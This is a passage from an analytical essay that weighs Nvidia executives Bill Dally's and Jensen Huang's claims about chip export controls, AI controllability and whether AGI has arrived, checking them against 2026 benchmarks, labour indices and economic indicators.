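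Export controls prevent sales that Nvidia would earn money from, so Dally had an obvious interest in this argument. Some of it is still right, since Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, and Nvidia isn't the only possible supplier. But export controls can matter even if they don't cut off every source of chips. Dally accepted that American chips may be the cheapest to run and the easiest to use, and a country that has to use worse ones will pay more and progress more slowly.

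His point about software also weakens his argument. If programmers' habits would protect a rival that had taken the lead, they also protect Nvidia now. His written statement counted more than 4 million developers and over 300 software libraries on Nvidia's platform. Reporting on Nvidia's 2026 conference, Tom's Hardware (2026) described a "flywheel" in which developers attract buyers and buyers attract more developers. Huang said there that the price of renting Nvidia's old Ampere chips had gone up. A general shortage of computing could explain the increase, but it is hardly a sign that customers had many equally good alternatives. Nvidia's own highlights of the event (NVIDIA, 2026) quote a Wall Street Journal headline about "$1 trillion in sales". These sources don't give Nvidia's market share, but they do show that the company has considerable power over who gets computing.

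The claim was weaker still for the equipment used to make chips. In 2023 one Dutch company, ASML, built all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest layers of the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. That is a chokepoint, even if other countries may find a way around it in time.

Dally's position on chips is also hard to reconcile with two other things he has said. He told Senator Marsha Blackburn that "we need to be very careful about who we sell our technology to", but such care achieves little if every refused buyer can get an equally good chip elsewhere. He has argued for years that hardware sets the pace of AI. If so, the leading supplier of that hardware has some influence over the pace, whether or not it wants governments to use that influence.

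### What Dally has said since

No later public statement has come to light in which Dally defends, revises or withdraws his 2023 claim. He did discuss human-level AI in London in November 2025, with Huang, Bengio and three other winners of the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. When the moderator asked how long machines would take to match human intelligence, Huang said that in a sense they already had and that it didn't matter.

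Dally called it the wrong question. According to a transcript from The Singju Post, he said "Our goal is to augment humans", not to replace them or be better than them. He wanted AI to do what most people can't, such as recognise 22,000 kinds of object or solve mathematical olympiad problems, and to leave people free to be creative and empathetic. He wasn't sure that AI would ever be capable of creativity or empathy.

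A goal doesn't determine what the technology will be able to do or what other companies will use it for. Another panellist immediately disagreed with Dally, saying he saw no reason in principle why machines couldn't eventually do almost everything people do. He also pointed out that many companies want AI to carry out AI research, including designing its successors.

Dally also emphasizes assistance when he discusses jobs. In 2023 he wrote that AI would "never replace your human doctor or nurse" and would make programmers more productive when there were too few of them. But in one of his examples from Nvidia, a program has replaced engineers on a task. Whenever the company moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw a library of up to 3,000 small circuits, which used to take eight people about ten months. The work is now done by a program trained by reinforcement learning, in which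 a model learns from rewards for good results. Dally says its designs are better than human ones. The engineers may well have moved on to more interesting work.

Dally gave this example in March 2026, in a conversation with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Dally asked how close the industry was to a model that could run experiments, select data and train the next version of itself. Dean said the industry was "not quite there yet", but that researchers could already describe an area of research in ordinary language and have a model carry out the experiments.

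Dally would like to tell an AI to design a new GPU, go skiing for a couple of days and return to find it finished, but he admitted that this is a long way off. He expects a master agent to direct specialised agents that negotiate with one another over the design, much as engineers do in meetings. In July, *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reported that Nvidia was using agents to speed up its chip engineering.

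Such a system could still fit Dally's 2023 rule if engineers checked the design before anyone manufactured it. But when he argued that people can control AI, he assumed that they choose what a model learns and what it is connected to. When models train their successors and agents settle the details among themselves, people make fewer of those choices, and engineers have to catch more problems in the final check.

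## Jensen Huang's five-year AGI forecast and his later claims that AGI has arrived

Dally called AGI that nobody can control "science fiction." Huang has talked more about when AGI will come, and his answer has changed with the definition of AGI.

At an economic forum at Stanford University on 1 March 2024, someone asked Huang how long it would take to build computers that think like people. He said AGI would come soon if it means passing human tests. If the computer science industry were given a list of "every single test that you can possibly imagine", he said, "I'm guessing in five years we'll do well on every single one." At the time, AI could pass bar exams but struggled with specialised medical tests such as gastroenterology, according to *Nvidia CEO backs computers to think like humans in five years* (2024), a Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE. Huang expected AI to pass the medical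 tests too.

Huang said AGI may be much further away by other definitions, because scientists still disagree about how human minds work and engineers need a defined goal. "You need to know what the definition of success is," he told the audience, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2024), an account published by SIEPR, the host institute.

Huang also said he was improving computing "by a million times over 10 years", which is about fourfold a year. That rate is close to the growth in training operations on Dally's chart and twice the yearly growth in a single GPU's performance, so Huang was probably counting larger systems and better algorithms too.

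### How the forecast stands in December 2026

The five years end in March 2029, more than two years from now, but on exams Huang already looks close to right. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had predicted that models would solve 32 percent of the problems by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September, as he reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name, which the company released on 3 September, scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part.

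The evidence on medicine is less direct. NDTV (2026) reproduced a post in which OpenAI announced a state-of-the-art result for Astra on HealthBench Pro, a medical benchmark. The benchmark isn't a gastroenterology exam, but the best models of 2026 would probably pass one.

The phrase "every single test" is harder to score. Taken literally, the forecast is very unlikely to come true, because one failed test would refute it and researchers keep writing new tests that current models fail. A fairer standard would be a list fixed in advance, such as the written exams people took in 2024. AI models may already do well on all of those, but somebody would have to check them all to be sure.

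Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test made up of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, show how much the verdict on Huang's forecast depends on how it is read. Astra scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what it remembers. With the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, it scored 62.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang predicted that "we", the industry, would do well, and building a good harness is part of the industry's work, so the higher score arguably counts in his favor. But the lower score is a better measure of general intelligence, which shouldn't depend so heavily on the software around the model.

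The same "we" allows different models to pass different tests. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that Astra trails Anthropic's Claude in some areas. If the list covers every test a human takes, as SIEPR paraphrased Huang, it includes driving tests and piano exams, which a language model can't take without a body.

The verdict changes most if the list covers paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent then managed 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Another two years of improvement at anything like that rate would bring the score close to the top. But today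 the best model still falls short on more than half of the projects, so on this reading Huang's forecast hasn't come true yet.

In Anthropic's table, Astra succeeds on about 21 percent of freelance projects, yet the same model solves nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems. An exam question usually has a known answer and contains everything needed to reach it, whereas a project takes many steps, and the client may reject all the work because of one bad mistake.

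Huang distinguishes between a job and the tasks it involves. In March 2026 he said that computers had become better than people at reading medical scans by about 2020, yet the number of radiologists had grown. He explained that a radiologist's purpose is to help diagnose disease, and that faster scans let hospitals see more patients. He meant to reassure people worried about their jobs, but his example is also a reason not to infer from a test score that AI can do a job.

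### The fifty-cent company

Huang mentioned the radiologists in a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had just defined AGI as an AI that could "essentially do your job", a definition Fridman called "ridiculous". Fridman explained that this meant starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars, including finding customers and managing a team. He asked whether that was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. Roytburg (2026) wrongly credits Huang with Fridman's definition in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

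Huang then made the standard much easier to meet. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he told Fridman. He suggested that an AI agent might create a little app that a few billion people use for 50 cents each, and that the company might go out of business shortly afterwards. Two billion users would bring in a billion dollars. But most people wouldn't call this running a successful business, since the company needs only one popular product and hardly any management, and it soon fails.

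Huang argued that many websites of the early internet era were no more sophisticated than those an agent can now produce. That is probably true, but he added that he couldn't have predicted any of their successes. If success is so hard to predict, luck matters a great deal, and one hit among thousands of apps made by agents would be weak evidence that agents have the intelligence to build companies.

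He also said only that such a company was "possible", a weaker claim than "achieved". Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg in September that it remains "a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, builds a billion-dollar business.

About a minute later, Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Fridman's first version of the test was whether an AI could do Huang's job of running Nvidia, and on that version Huang's answer was close to a no. But he was talking about the agents of March 2026, and he didn't rule out a future AI doing it.

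### From "senseless" to "arrived"

On Nvidia's earnings call of 26 August, the analyst Ben Reitzes said that OpenAI expected it could reach AGI by the end of the year, and asked how that would affect demand for chips. Huang answered that demand would rise further, because companies will have agents running all the time instead of waiting for a person's prompt. He added that agents already update their own written instructions after a task to do better next time, a loose form of self-improvement. "For many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI," he said, and he called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". According to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), he thought it mattered more that AI does useful work and generates tokens profitably, and that more computing would generate more tokens.

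"Many tasks" is a weak criterion because it leaves out the generality that distinguishes AGI from, say, a program that plays only chess. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* makes a related complaint, that nobody can agree on which tasks or which humans an AGI has to match. Huang was already impatient with the term in November 2025, when he said in London that the question of when machines would match human intelligence didn't matter.

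Eleven days after the call, he wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." He congratulated OpenAI on Astra and said the company had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more GPUs coming online next. He referred to four years of progress, from ChatGPT in November 2022 through the reasoning model o1 to Astra, but did not define AGI or specify a threshold for it.

On 15 September, at the All-In Summit, he agreed again that AGI was here and this time explained what he meant. He said he needs a self-driving car only to drive, not to make him an omelette, and that within that narrow domain it is already superintelligent, with a tenth as many accidents as human drivers. According to *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026), a Chinese report with a long transcript, he also named protein synthesis as a field where AI has reached that point. A car that can drive but can't cook is the usual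 example of narrow AI, so his criterion for AGI is nearly the opposite of the ordinary one.

Huang's 2026 statements are consistent if by AGI he means AI that does many separate things well enough to be worth paying for. But AI had met that standard well before September, and it is unclear what "arrived" with Astra if the industry had already achieved AGI in March. That standard also differs greatly from his position at Stanford, where he wanted success defined before anyone aimed at it. His 2024 answer was the best of the five because he named a criterion and a date that other people can check.

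OpenAI itself isn't officially calling GPT-6 Astra AGI, Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* calls it the most intelligent model in the world and lists benchmark results. But the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

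In another interview Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing". PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports him saying that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross most people's threshold. His claim covers perhaps a year or two, and he allows that people will date AGI differently, but Huang restated it as a definite claim about one model.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Remote Labor Index covers only freelance projects that people can do on a computer, but Astra's score of 21 percent on it is hard to reconcile with "most". ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming AGI based on Astra's scores, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there wasn't enough evidence yet.

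### The chip seller's interest

The AI critic Gary Marcus responded to Huang's September post by asking whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. TechSpot wrote that in both March and September, Huang sounded as if he was trying to sell more chips.

Nvidia's financial incentive is large. The company told investors in August that it had put nearly $50 billion into frontier AI labs, and that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing equipment. Nvidia puts its potential revenue per gigawatt at $25 billion for the Blackwell generation and $40 billion for its successor, Vera Rubin, so those commitments could be worth roughly $300 billion to $480 billion. Chase Lochmiller, whom Huang was replying to on X, also had an interest. He runs Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and he had just called the town "the birthplace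 of AGI".

But as The Next Web points out, none of this makes the claim false. Nvidia was also selling AI chips in March 2024, when Huang made his forecast about exams, and that forecast has held up well. If Huang hoped to raise Nvidia's share price, he didn't succeed. Roytburg reports that the shares fell 0.3 percent after the podcast and 2 percent on the first trading day after the September post, although CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, rose 15 percent.

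Readers can set aside Huang's vested interest when others can test his claims, because the results don't depend on who cites them. His interest matters more when he doesn't specify what counts as AGI. The term has no agreed definition, so a speaker who wants AGI to have arrived can usually find a sense in which it has, and Huang used several in 2026. His word alone is therefore weak evidence, even if he sincerely believes it and knows more than most people about what the labs are doing.

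### Criteria that don't come from Huang

One widely cited definition, which Roytburg quotes, requires an AI to think at least as flexibly and as well as a well-educated adult. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten concrete tests, which include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Some of these are too demanding, since very few well-educated adults could write such a screenplay. The video game test is fairer and resembles ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's result depended heavily on the harness.

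The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that although the models are astounding, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" by the standard of a well-educated adult. He had asked an AI to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours, so it finished the task without being able to take it over from him. He was using GPT-5.6, so his experience doesn't count directly against Astra.

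Halperin prefers an economic test based on real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors believed that AI would soon make the economy grow by 10 percent a year, real rates should be near 10 percent. They have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but they hardly moved when Astra was released. Halperin also cites a paper by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have fallen on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

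However, interest rates reflect what investors expect AI to do for growth, and AI could match people at most mental work for years before companies reorganised around it. Investors can also be wrong. Todd found that professional forecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress over the previous eighteen months by more than AI experts had.
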